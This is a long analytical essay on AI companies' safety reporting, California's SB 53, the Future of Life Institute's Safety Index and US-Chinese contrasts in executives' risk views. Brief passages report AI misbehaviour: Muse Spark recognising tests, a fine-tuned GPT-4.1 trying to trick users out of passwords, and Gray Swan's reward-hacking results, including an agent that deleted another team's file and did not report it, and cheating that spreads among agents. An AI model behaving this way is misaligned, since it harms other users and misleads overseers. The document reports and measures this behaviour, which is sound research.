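Meta's next reports were uneven. *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* covers a version that uses several agents at once, and concentrates on the framework's three main risks. Meta (2026) dated its evaluation report for Muse Spark 1.1 to 9 July, the day Fortune (2026) gives for the release. Meta again found high risk before safeguards and moderate or lower risk afterwards.

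Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026), published on 12 October, announced the company's most capable models yet. Meta published a model card but wrote that a full report with more safety tests would follow "soon", according to Pogorelec's *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (2026). As in the earlier reports, Meta wrote in the card that it could not rule out high chemical and biological risk without safeguards, and judged the remaining risk moderate or lower. Meta also called Muse Wonder "our most aligned model to date".

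The timing of Meta's safety evidence matters more for Muse Wonder than it did for Muse Spark, because Meta offered Muse Wonder to outside developers on the first day, and they can build it into products that Meta does not design. In April Meta put off a full assessment of whether Muse Spark could help expert groups create new kinds of biological weapon, on the grounds that it was releasing the model only in its own assistant. Muse Wonder's broader access calls for more evidence at launch, but Meta left some of it for later.

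Open weights raise a similar problem. eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* reports that Meta withheld Muse Spark's weights over safety concerns, then promised in August to open a version of the model. In its April report, Meta assumed that users had no access to the weights, so it did not test what would happen if someone retrained the model to remove its refusals. The framework requires Meta to consider such attackers before an open release and update the model's report. If Meta follows that rule, the public will learn whether the safeguards still work after retraining.

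### Better marks, and a former employee's silence

Meta rose from sixth to fourth place in the summer 2026 AI Safety Index. The Future of Life Institute credited Meta with describing in more detail how its models could cause catastrophes, and with offering bug bounties (rewards for finding faults) that cover catastrophic risks. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so the improvement does not reflect Zuckerberg's essay or the later Muse releases.

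The reviewers still wanted measurable thresholds and outside audits of the framework. The criticism of the thresholds seems a little harsh, since Meta gives more numbers than xAI now does, but Meta calls several of them illustrative and reserves the right to change them. The reviewers cited Meta's rules on loss of control as a constructive attempt, but judged the industry's efforts in this area "entirely inadequate" and gave Meta an F for existential safety.

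In its sharpest comment, the panel considered Meta's written whistleblowing policy reasonable but thought the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that forbids criticising the company. The best-known case involves Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook policy director who published a critical memoir in March 2025. Meta called the book a mixture of old and false claims, and persuaded an arbitrator to bar her temporarily from promoting it.

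A safety report depends on staff who will object when it is wrong. Meta promises in the new framework to protect employees who report breaches internally, but an employee who has watched the company pursue a former colleague may doubt that the protection covers speaking in public. Her memoir was not mainly about AI safety, and the case does not prove that Meta has silenced anyone who tests Muse.

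### Meta's refusal in Europe

Meta refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice in July 2025. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, wrote that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". He said the code created legal uncertainty for developers and contained measures that went far beyond the AI Act. He also argued that it would slow the development and use of advanced AI in Europe and hurt European companies that wanted to build on that technology.

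Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and the French company Mistral signed the whole code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and complained that other parts, particularly those on copyright, would harm innovation. Meta could also have signed only that chapter if its main objections had been to the others.

Meta must still comply with the AI Act and show by other means that it does. Constantin (2026), in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*, notes that Meta's filing for Muse Wonder depends partly on whether it publishes the model's weights, and that it had not announced a decision at launch.

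Meta's refusal to sign the code is better evidence of its attitude to European regulation than of how it tests its models. Its 2026 framework now covers much of what the code requires, including cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control, but it leaves nuclear and radiological weapons for further research and does not treat harmful manipulation as a main risk. Signing does not guarantee good practice either. Mistral signed, and the reviewers ranked it last of nine companies and gave its safety framework an F.

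### Google and OpenAI in the spring of 2025

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most intelligent model, on 25 March 2025. It published no model card for three weeks, though in 2023 it had promised the White House that it would report on the safety of every significant new public model. Tulsee Doshi, who led the Gemini product, told TechCrunch that the release was "experimental" and that Google had already tested the model for safety. Google planned to publish the card when the model became generally available. But people were already using the model, and the experimental label did not reduce the harm a dangerous answer could do.

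The card that Google published on 16 April was six pages long and did not mention the company's safety framework. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, told *Fortune* that it suggested a race to the bottom on safety and transparency. In later documents, Google added more detail and disclosed that Gemini 2.5 Pro had crossed an early-warning threshold for hacking ability, though it judged that the model had not reached the dangerous level.

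In August, 60 British politicians accused Google of breaking the commitments it made at a 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Google replied that it was keeping them and that outside experts had tested the model. But it told TIME that it had given the model to the UK AI Security Institute only after releasing it.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to developers on 14 April 2025, two days before Google's card came out, and published no system card for it. A spokesperson, Shaokyi Amdo, told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" and would not get a system card. OpenAI later added that the model was no more intelligent than o3, for which it had published a card. This argument is reasonable for the most extreme dangers, because a weaker model is unlikely to introduce a catastrophic ability that a stronger one lacks.

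The argument is less convincing about behaviour, since a weaker model can still be less reliable. Within days Owain Evans, an AI researcher at Oxford, reported that after extra training on insecure code, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers more often than the older GPT-4o. Some answers were attempts to trick users into revealing their passwords. Ordinary customers were not using a model trained this way, but developers who adapt models had reason to want to know about such results. In May OpenAI opened a web page with some safety scores for its models, including GPT-4.1.

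Google and OpenAI have since published safety reports for their main models more promptly. Google released a model card and a separate report under its safety framework with Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, and OpenAI issued system cards for GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 in early 2026. The Future of Life Institute's panel ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, citing its broad range of tests and work with outside testers. The panel also wrote that reassuring messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match their companies' conduct.

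### What a thin report proves

Economist Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) argues for treating silence as bad news. If sellers can easily prove the quality of their goods, those with the best goods will do so. Buyers will then think less of everyone who stays silent, so the next-best sellers will also disclose, and eventually only those with the worst goods have a reason to say nothing.

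This argument fits AI companies poorly because a full report is burdensome to publish and hard for outsiders to check. It takes staff time during a hurried launch, gives lawyers material for a lawsuit, and may help competitors or criminals. A company may therefore test carefully and publish little. Google seems to have partly done this with Gemini 2.5 Pro, since it had done more testing than its first model card revealed.

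A thin report is still evidence that a company tests badly. Nobody knows the real figures, but suppose that 50 of 100 companies test well and 50 test badly, and that 40 of the good testers publish full reports but only 15 of the bad ones do. Of the 45 companies with thin reports, 35, or 78%, would be bad testers. Anyone who condemned all 45 would be wrong about the other ten.

A long report can mislead too. Muse Spark can recognise tests, which raises doubts about some of its good results, and more tests of the same kind would not remove those doubts. Companies also choose which results to emphasise. Outsiders can learn more when somebody else runs the tests, even a competitor. Meta's report gives Gemini 3.1 Pro a score of 51.4% on Agentic Misalignment, just over the limit Meta set for its own models. Meta had an interest in making a rival look bad, but Google or anyone else with access to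 the model can repeat the test.

### What California's law has changed

Senate Bill 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, has probably made Meta's framework more detailed. Several additions in the April version closely match the law. Meta now defines a frontier model partly by the law's computing threshold, plans whistleblower protections, and promises to send authorities summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. The law may not be the only cause, since critics were also pressing Meta and the company was preparing a much stronger model.

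The explanations companies gave in 2025 are now harder to use. With each new frontier model, the law requires a report summarising the company's assessment of catastrophic risks, the results and the involvement of outside evaluators. OpenAI could still release a model like GPT-4.1 without this report if the model fell below the computing threshold, but it would have to rely on the law's definition of "frontier" instead of its own. Google's defence might still work, because the law exempts access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model, but a release to the general public would be hard to describe that way.

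A model card can be enough to satisfy the law, so Meta could comply on the day it released Muse Wonder and leave the fuller report for later. The law's ban on materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk could also encourage lawyers to keep reports short.

The first public test of California's law involved OpenAI. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the company had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards against misalignment that its own framework required for a model with high hacking ability. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only if the model could also work independently for long periods, but admitted that the wording was ambiguous. It said it was confident that it had complied with the law. Before 2026 the dispute would have been only about a broken promise, but California's attorney general can now seek up to $1 million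 for each violation, an amount Meta takes in as revenue every few minutes.

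## American and Chinese developers graded on one scale

American and Chinese AI companies publish different kinds of documents under different laws, which makes their safety work hard to compare. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index makes this easier by having outside experts grade leading developers on one scale twice a year. The Summer 2026 edition covers five American companies, three Chinese ones and France's Mistral.

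### How the panel grades

The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators, which they group into six domains:

- risk assessment, or how well a company tests its current models for dangerous abilities;
- current harms, which covers scores on safety benchmarks, real incidents and military use;
- safety frameworks;
- existential safety, or preparation for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities;
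- governance and accountability, including protection for whistleblowers;
- information sharing, including what leaders say in public.

Seven reviewers read this evidence and gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew best. The reviewers included Stuart Russell, from the 2019 debate with LeCun, and Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. Each reviewer decides how much each indicator counts within a domain. An A is worth 4 points, a C 2 and an F 0, and a plus or minus changes the grade by about 0.3. A company's score in each domain is the average of the reviewers' grades, and its overall score is the average of the six domain scores.

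| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (US) | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI (US) | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind (US) | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta (US) | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai (China) | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
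| Alibaba Cloud (China) | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI (US) | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek (China) | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral (France) | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but it belongs to Google and counts as American here.

Small differences in the overall scores mean little. If a domain had four graders and one of them raised a company's grade by a full letter, the company's overall score would rise by about 0.04, which is more than Z.ai's 0.01 lead over Alibaba Cloud.

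Because one company from each region failed, the institute concluded that inadequate safety is "a global problem, not a regional one". Digital Journal's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) also stressed that the failure was global. But the regions did not necessarily do equally well, since one of the five American companies failed, as did one of the three Chinese companies and the only European one.

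The gap between American and Chinese companies varies by domain. With letter grades converted back into points, the American companies average about 1.5 for current harms and the Chinese companies about 1.4, with Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud both scoring higher than Meta and xAI. In risk assessment, the American average is about 1.8 and the Chinese average is zero. The gap is also more than a full point in safety frameworks, governance and information sharing.

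The two countries' scores are therefore closest in the domain that depends most on how models behave, and furthest apart where companies have to describe their own procedures. Chinese companies may do little testing or publish little of it. None of the nine companies, including the leaders, had run a controlled trial of how much its flagship model helps people cause harm. OpenAI, which scored highest on risk assessment, said outside tests of GPT-5.5 finished only after the model was in broad use inside the company.

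### The gap between the countries

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) scores the same eight American and Chinese companies, so readers can repeat each comparison.

| | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| American mean | 1.87 | 1.78 |
| Chinese mean | 1.04 | 0.74 |
| Gap between the means | 0.83 | 1.04 |
| American mean without Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind | 1.14 | 0.99 |
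| Gap without those three | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Best American score minus worst | 1.57 | 2.01 |
| American median | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Chinese median | 1.02 | 0.87 |

In the summer, the average American company scored about one full letter grade above the average Chinese company. Most of that gap came from three firms. Without them, it falls from 1.04 to 0.25 in the summer and almost disappears in the winter. The gap between Anthropic and xAI is about twice the gap between the two countries' averages.

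Leaving out only the best American firms makes the gap smaller whatever caused it, so these figures don't show that a few unusual companies explain the contrast. Leaving out the best company from each country instead gives a gap of about 0.90. The medians, which a single very good or bad company affects less, differ by 1.14 in the summer, slightly more than the means.

Comparing the spread within the United States with the gap between countries is also a little unfair, because the spread depends only on the best and worst companies and tends to be larger in a bigger group. Variance is a fairer measure because it uses all eight scores. The difference between the two countries' means accounts for about 43% of the variance in the summer scores, and differences among companies in the same country account for the other 57%.

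The gap is also fairly large for a coincidence. Of the 56 ways to label three of the eight companies Chinese, only three would put the "American" mean at least 1.04 above the "Chinese" mean. This check is rough because the institute did not choose the companies at random.

The means and medians show that American companies in the Index usually score higher than Chinese ones. The calculation without the top three addresses the narrower question of whether being American is enough to earn good marks. It is not, since xAI scored below both Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, though Meta scored above all three Chinese companies. The best American company outscored the best Chinese one by 1.78 points, but the gap between the lowest scorers from each country was only 0.18. None of this explains why the sample has three high-scoring American companies and no high-scoring Chinese ones.

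The gap between the American and Chinese means widened by about 0.2 in half a year, mainly because the Chinese scores fell. DeepSeek lost 0.55 points, and xAI lost almost as much. National culture does not change that quickly. Some companies may have got worse, but the institute also added indicators on incidents and military use, and two reviewers left and one joined.

### What leaders say about extreme risk

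One indicator covers whether a company and its leaders publicly acknowledge that AI could cause a catastrophe, and how often and how specifically they discuss it. This is especially relevant to the contrast people draw between American and Chinese executives. The institute publishes the evidence for this indicator but no separate grade, so outsiders cannot tell how much it affected a company's score.

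According to the evidence, Anthropic and its leaders are among the most consistent in raising extreme risks. Amodei puts the chance of a catastrophic outcome at roughly 25%. OpenAI sometimes discusses these risks, and Altman has become more optimistic. In 2023 he urged the US Senate to require licences for powerful AI, but two years later he told lawmakers that requiring government approval would be "disastrous".

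Google's leaders differ on AI risk. Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has compared the risks of AI to climate change and warned against another slow international response. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said at a 2025 summit in Paris that the biggest risk could be missing out. Meta used to say little about catastrophic risk but has said more since it changed its AI leadership in 2025. Musk warns about AI risk, but his company xAI says almost nothing about it.

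The Chinese companies are quieter, but they are not all alike. Alibaba Cloud and its leaders rarely discuss extreme risk. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, hardly ever speaks in public, but his silence is weak evidence of what he believes, because the Future of Life Institute cites a Reuters report that Beijing told the company not to talk to the media without approval. One of DeepSeek's researchers, Chen Deli, has given a serious warning, though about jobs rather than extinction. He told a state-backed conference that AI could eventually free people from work entirely and that this would shake society "to its core".

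Z.ai is the clearest exception, because its chief executive, Peng Zhang, signed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. No corporate leader from any other company in the Index signed it, though six employees of Anthropic, five of Google DeepMind and four of OpenAI did. The heads of those three companies had signed an earlier, milder statement about the risk of extinction, which did not call for a halt to development.

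Z.ai does not brand itself as a safety-focused firm. Its official communications do not discuss extreme risk, and it still develops advanced models. But by signing, Peng publicly supported a stronger restriction than Amodei, Altman or Hassabis did, which is hard to explain if Chinese culture prevents executives from discussing extreme risk. The clearest dismissals in the evidence come from Western companies. Arthur Mensch, who runs Mistral, calls warnings about extreme risk "distraction tactics", and Zuckerberg and LeCun expressed the strongest doubts among the major companies when LeCun was still at Meta.

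### Safety staff and money

The institute also sent the companies a survey, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai replied. xAI did not reply, for the first time since the first edition. In one question, the institute asked companies to name their technical safety teams, describe the work and estimate the number of full-time technical staff.

Only Z.ai gave a headcount. It said its Safety Center had "10+" technical staff, working on immediate product safety, such as filters and resistance to attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. Most of that work is probably about misuse, so the figure is a poor measure of how many people work on alignment. OpenAI listed eight teams and projects, including one on automating alignment research. Anthropic pointed to its work on alignment, interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) and other areas. Meta named two teams.

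The survey did not ask how much money or computing power companies spend on safety, but OpenAI volunteered some figures. Its nonprofit foundation has initially committed $25 billion to health research and "AI resilience", which includes independent testing, industry standards and basic safety research. In March 2026 the foundation promised to invest at least the first $1 billion within a year. OpenAI did not divide the total between health and resilience, or say how much of the resilience money would go to alignment, so these figures don't show how much it spends on alignment.

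Apart from Anthropic's one-week estimate of 6% and OpenAI's figure for monitoring, the nine companies do not appear to have published spending figures. The contrast between countries is therefore mostly in whether executives talk about spending on alignment. Anthropic probably spends a larger share than DeepSeek, since it publishes much more safety research, but nobody outside the companies can say so with confidence.

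Political spending by people in the industry is sometimes easier to find out. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports rules for AI. Greg Brockman of OpenAI co-founded Leading the Future, which has raised more than $125 million and opposes what it considers burdensome regulation, including compulsory safety tests before release. OpenAI says it does not directly fund such groups. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed an Illinois bill on frontier AI safety, while a trade association that includes Google and Meta opposed it.

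### Weaker promises to pause

Meta was one of four companies that weakened their earlier promises to pause. Anthropic's revised Responsible Scaling Policy of February 2026 replaced several binding commitments with industry-wide recommendations that the company does not promise to follow alone. OpenAI allowed itself to adjust its requirements in response to competitors. Reviewers judged that Google DeepMind had effectively cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework.

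Companies make such promises conditional because they fear losing their lead. But a promise to pause matters most when a company's own model is dangerous and its rivals are still racing, so a promise that no longer applies in that situation offers little protection.

Russell went further in a statement that the Future of Life Institute published with the results. He said companies now plan to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". That overstates what some of them have written. Meta, for example, still requires safeguards that reduce the risk before release. OpenAI also behaved better than the weaker wording would suggest when it paused some work on Astra in August.

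The Chinese companies in the Index had published no safety frameworks, so they had no comparable promises to weaken. Z.ai had signed the international commitments made in Seoul in 2024, which include publishing a framework, but had not published one. Mistral had also signed and had not published one either. A conditional promise is still better than none if it makes a company test its models and explain its decisions. The four companies that retreated have the four highest grades for their frameworks.

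### How often the models cheat

Tests of finished models give some evidence that does not depend on what executives promise. On 1 December 2026 the security start-up Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its tests. It includes a test of reward hacking, or cheating, on ordinary tasks, and Gray Swan has run it on twenty models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, with five repeats of each variant.

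In one case, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting what it had done. This kind of cheating can look like success to anyone who checks only the free space.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated | Developer's Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% | 2.28 |
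| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% | 2.28 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% | 2.66 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% | 2.01 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% | 2.01 |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% | 0.65 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% | 2.01 |

The results partly match the Index. OpenAI and Anthropic made all seven of the models that cheated least, and xAI's Grok cheated in about half its runs. That figure gives little support to Musk's hopes for a truth-seeking AI. Google does not fit the pattern, because one of its models cheated in 8% of runs and another in 63%, a larger gap than the one between the best OpenAI model and Grok. A company's general approach to safety is not enough to predict how each of its models will behave.

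Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes the argument that such results matter because an agent that cheats when little is at stake may also cheat when much more is. That is plausible, but the test does not show how often it would happen. A low rate of cheating is also less reassuring when agents work in groups. In 17 experiments with six frontier models and about 20,000 agents, Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, found that agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat. When the teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated.

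*New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that open-weight models did worst in Gray Swan's tests. The best open-weight models are Chinese, but the weakness may come from openness more than nationality. In Gray Swan's November contest to get around models' safeguards, the easiest of 24 models to break was Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an open-weight model from Jensen Huang's Nvidia. Attackers succeeded in 11.4% of attempts against it, compared with 0.3% against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, the hardest to break.

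Gray Swan sells protection for AI systems, so it has a commercial interest in these results. It also keeps its test questions private, which stops developers from training on them but makes the tests harder for outsiders to check. Its figures are still better evidence of how a model behaves than a chief executive's essay is.

### Reasons for caution about the Index

The indicators partly reflect the institute's own campaigns on AI risk. One records whether people at a company endorsed the institute's superintelligence statement, and another whether the company answered the institute's survey. These are only two of 37 indicators. Refusing to answer questions about safety is relevant to transparency, but a company can be careful about safety without supporting the institute's campaigns.

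Most of the evidence comes from documents that companies chose to publish. The institute admits that it often cannot tell a company that does poor work from one that says little about good work, and that it must assume official reports are truthful. Relying on published documents probably favours Anthropic, which publishes a great deal. Z.ai told the institute that it had an internal plan for keeping very advanced AI safe but had not published it because the field was changing so quickly, so outsiders cannot judge how good the plan is.

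Differences in law also make the comparison harder. American companies often make voluntary promises, while Chinese companies respond more to regulations, official standards and even draft rules. China requires AI services to pass security assessments before launch and to report certain incidents, and the authorities can fine companies or suspend their services. The institute therefore gave reviewers a summary of these rules. In the survey, Z.ai said it had a written policy of notifying a regulator if tests showed that a model's risk was unacceptable, while OpenAI said it had no written requirement to notify anyone outside the company.

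Chinese law does not make up for all the missing documents. According to the institute, China had no binding national rule that explicitly addressed the risks of frontier AI when the evidence was gathered. Reviewers described leaving the problem to the government as "complete passivity". That criticism is reasonable for a company building very powerful AI, but a company that waits for official instructions can get the same F on the Index as one whose leader ridicules the danger, even though the two are behaving differently.

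Mistral complained to Axios that the institute's method penalises open models, since customers decide how to adapt them and what protections to add. The institute does mark companies on whether they prevent customers from removing a model's safeguards through extra training, which is very hard for a company that releases its weights. That may lower Chinese companies' marks too. The removal of safeguards is still a real risk, so a safety index should count it, but the risk follows from releasing the weights, a business decision that companies in any country can make.

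Three companies are also too few to represent China. The institute chose companies mainly by their models' performance, but kept DeepSeek for one more edition even though it had fallen out of the top ten. Without DeepSeek, the Chinese mean would rise from 0.74 to about 0.88. The Index leaves out ByteDance, Tencent and Moonshot AI in China, and Microsoft and Nvidia in the United States. Adding a few of them could widen or narrow the gap between the countries.

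## Whether company or country explains the contrast

Three American companies and no Chinese ones score high on the AI Safety Index, but the grades do not show why. National culture is one possible cause. Another is that people who already feared AI founded a few of the American firms. The Chinese government may also limit what executives say in public. The cause may also be commercial, because companies that are behind, or that give their models away, gain less from warnings than leaders that sell closed models.

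More than one of these could be true, but they lead to different expectations.

| Explanation | Who should warn about AI | What should change the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| National culture | Most American executives and few Chinese ones, whatever their companies sell | Very little, except over many years |
| Worried founders | Companies started by people who feared AI before they had a product, in any country | New founders or new leaders |
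| Government rules | Executives whose governments allow or encourage it | A new official line |
| Market position | Leaders that sell closed models | A follower catching up, or a company opening or closing its models |

The answer matters for policy. Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, describes an argument he often hears: America must slow down before AI escapes human control, but it cannot unless China does, and China will not. If culture keeps Chinese executives quiet, China probably will not slow down. But if they are quiet because their models are behind, they may start to worry as they catch up.

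### What Chinese executives have said

Peng Zhang, the chief executive of Z.ai, spoke about alignment more than a year before he signed the statement against superintelligence. In May 2024, when the company was still called Zhipu, he said developers had to prioritise safety measures "to align AI systems with human values and ethical standards". The UK government published his remark in a press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, alongside statements from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. He was the only company representative in it who mentioned aligning AI.

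Z.ai's co-founder and chief scientist, Tang Jie, has expressed both confidence and worry. *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI* (Popa, 2026) reports that in July 2026 he argued that AI security comes from openness, not barriers. *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (Li, 2026) reports that in November he called recursive self-improvement an important route to human-level AI, but said it would create new risks for human oversight. Z.ai is still pursuing it, and wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). Pursuing it does not make Tang insincere, since Anthropic also builds the technology it warns about.

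The views of DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, are harder to determine. When the founders of five other Hangzhou start-ups appeared together at a conference in November 2025, he sent a researcher in his place, according to Geopolitechs' *China's "Hangzhou Six Young Dragons" Share the Stage* (2025). The researcher, Chen Deli, warned about jobs. Gizmodo's *I view the impact it could have on society negatively* reports that Chen also said technology companies would have to become society's "defender". But he thought a slowdown was unlikely because "everyone is trying to profit from it", DIGITIMES reported.

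Liang himself has come closest to a warning in a DeepSeek paper he co-wrote. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, notes that the paper calls the behaviour of AI agents potentially "untrustworthy". He may have meant only that agents are unreliable, a much weaker claim than that they might escape human control.

Eddie Wu, who runs Alibaba, is far more enthusiastic. On 24 September 2025 he told the company's developer conference that AI would reach superintelligence in three stages. It had first learned from human text and was now starting to use tools and act for people. In the third stage it would build its own training systems and improve its design until it surpassed humans. Humanity would then press the "accelerator" on technological progress, he said. In the full translation, Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO*, Wu asks how people will coexist with superintelligence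 and says he is optimistic. He doesn't mention alignment or loss of control.

Wu was speaking to programmers who use Alibaba's cloud, and the company was spending 380 billion yuan, or about $52 billion, on AI infrastructure over three years. Few executives would express doubts on such an occasion. Still, jacquesthibs suspects that Chinese companies are calm because they believe in human-level AI but not yet in superintelligence, and the speech is evidence against that explanation because Wu expects superintelligence and welcomes it.

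Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, has suggested that China is behind in AI. He wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the "type of risk" that American companies were debating. He said Chinese developers might need to speed up so that they could "also feel the risks", though he acknowledged the need for balance. This is an odd safety policy, because a company that waits to feel a danger may have little time left to prevent it.

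None of these executives cites his own company's spending on alignment as a reason to trust it. Other Chinese figures have asked the industry to spend more. Shortly before the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, England, several Chinese academics, including the computer scientist Andrew Yao, signed a statement that called advanced AI an existential risk and asked developers to devote 30% of their research budgets to safety. That is five times the share of research computing power that Anthropic estimated for itself in 2026, although the two measures are not strictly comparable.

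Zhang Hongjiang, a Chinese venture capitalist, made a similar request in September 2026, in an interview published in Yicai Global's *Far Greater Priority Should be Given to AI Security, Insider Says*. He said that global investment in keeping AI under control was far from adequate, and that the industry should put more resources into testing models than into making them more capable. Amodei could have said much the same, but he would probably have added what Anthropic was doing about it.

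### Promises made in Seoul and in China

At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Zhipu was the only Chinese one. MLex (2025) reported that four more companies joined in February 2025: Nvidia and the start-up Magic from the United States, and MiniMax and 01.AI from China. Huang, Zuckerberg and Musk therefore run companies that made the same promises as Amodei's.

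DeepSeek and Alibaba did not sign in Seoul, but in December 2024 they and 15 other Chinese companies signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). The others included Baidu, ByteDance, Huawei and Tencent, and the three Chinese companies on the Seoul list. Singer (2025) argues in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* that the Seoul commitments probably inspired the Chinese ones, because the two texts are so similar.

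| | Seoul, May 2024 | China, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| First signatories | 16 companies, nine American and one Chinese | 17 companies, all Chinese |
| Organisers | British and South Korean governments | An industry alliance guided by a Chinese ministry |
| Dangerous models | Set thresholds for intolerable risk | Define "realistic safety risk baselines" |
| If safeguards are not enough | Do not develop or deploy the model | No promise to stop |
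| Other subjects | Accountability and public transparency | Data, infrastructure, open-source models, agents and robots |
| Amount to spend on safety | None given | None given |

The Chinese companies promised to put a named leader in charge of AI safety, set up specialised teams and study "uncontrollable elements" in agents. They called such commitments "key to earning the trust of the global community". This comes close to American talk of alignment spending, since the companies offer their safety staff as a reason to trust them. But they use "safety" broadly. Much of the text concerns stolen data and hacked computers, and a company could keep most of the promises without working on alignment.

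The missing promise to stop is a more serious difference. Singer suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive when Beijing wanted to show that it welcomed AI, after an earlier crackdown on technology companies hurt confidence. If he is right, the gap is due more to economic policy than to culture. The gap also matters less than it did in 2024, because four of the American signatories have since weakened their promises to pause.

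AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* asks whether China's safety efforts are mostly talk. DeepSeek and other signatories reported in July 2025 on how they had carried out their commitments, but Z.ai still had not published a safety framework a year later. Singer notes that recommendations from the same alliance in 2019 and 2020 formed the basis of Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A Chinese company may therefore sign to prepare for a law, while an American company may sign to try to show that it doesn't need one.

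### Optimistic publics and sceptical executives

Chinese people are much more positive about AI than Americans. In a 2024 survey by the polling company Ipsos, 83% of Chinese respondents but 39% of Americans said AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks. Edelman, a public-relations firm, found in late 2025 that 87% of people in China trusted AI, compared with 32% in the United States. Ipsos's Chinese respondents were more urban and better educated than the country as a whole, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

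The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) reports that many people in China find doomsday warnings remote and distinctly Western. It says that researchers in Silicon Valley have nightmares about an AI that nobody can stop, whereas the authorities in Beijing might simply shut it down, cut off the internet and arrest whoever was responsible. This confidence that an AI could be stopped may depend on China's powerful government as much as on its culture, and it would be misplaced if a rogue AI had already copied itself to computers abroad.

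Public optimism is a weak explanation of what executives say. The surveys covered AI in general or the products people use, and someone who likes a chatbot can still fear superintelligence. People may also trust AI because they often hear executives and officials praise it, rather than the other way around. And executives can respond to a nervous public in opposite ways. Amodei and Huang speak to the same Americans, but Amodei warns them while Huang tries to calm them down.

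France is a useful comparison because its public is about as wary as America's. In the Ipsos survey, 41% of French respondents thought the benefits of AI products outweighed the drawbacks. Yet Arthur Mensch, who runs Mistral, rejects the idea of extreme risk more firmly than any Chinese executive described here. According to the Future of Life Institute, he has called such risk "ill defined" and said there was little scientific evidence for it. He also compared the pursuit of human-level AI to "creating God" and said that, as an atheist, he did not believe in it.

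The sceptics come from more than one country, and so do the people who warn about AI. Zuckerberg is American and resists a slowdown. Huang, who has spent most of his life in the United States, dismisses the risk of extinction as flatly as LeCun, who was born in France and makes many of the same arguments. French culture may encourage this kind of scepticism, but it wouldn't explain Zuckerberg's or Huang's. Among those who warn, Demis Hassabis is British, and Google DeepMind, which he runs, began in London.

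Culture may matter more within small groups than across a whole country. Many of the people who worry about extinction know each other, read the same online forums, and live around San Francisco, London or Oxford. Most Americans do not belong to this culture, and if it explains Anthropic, it does so through a few founders and their friends.

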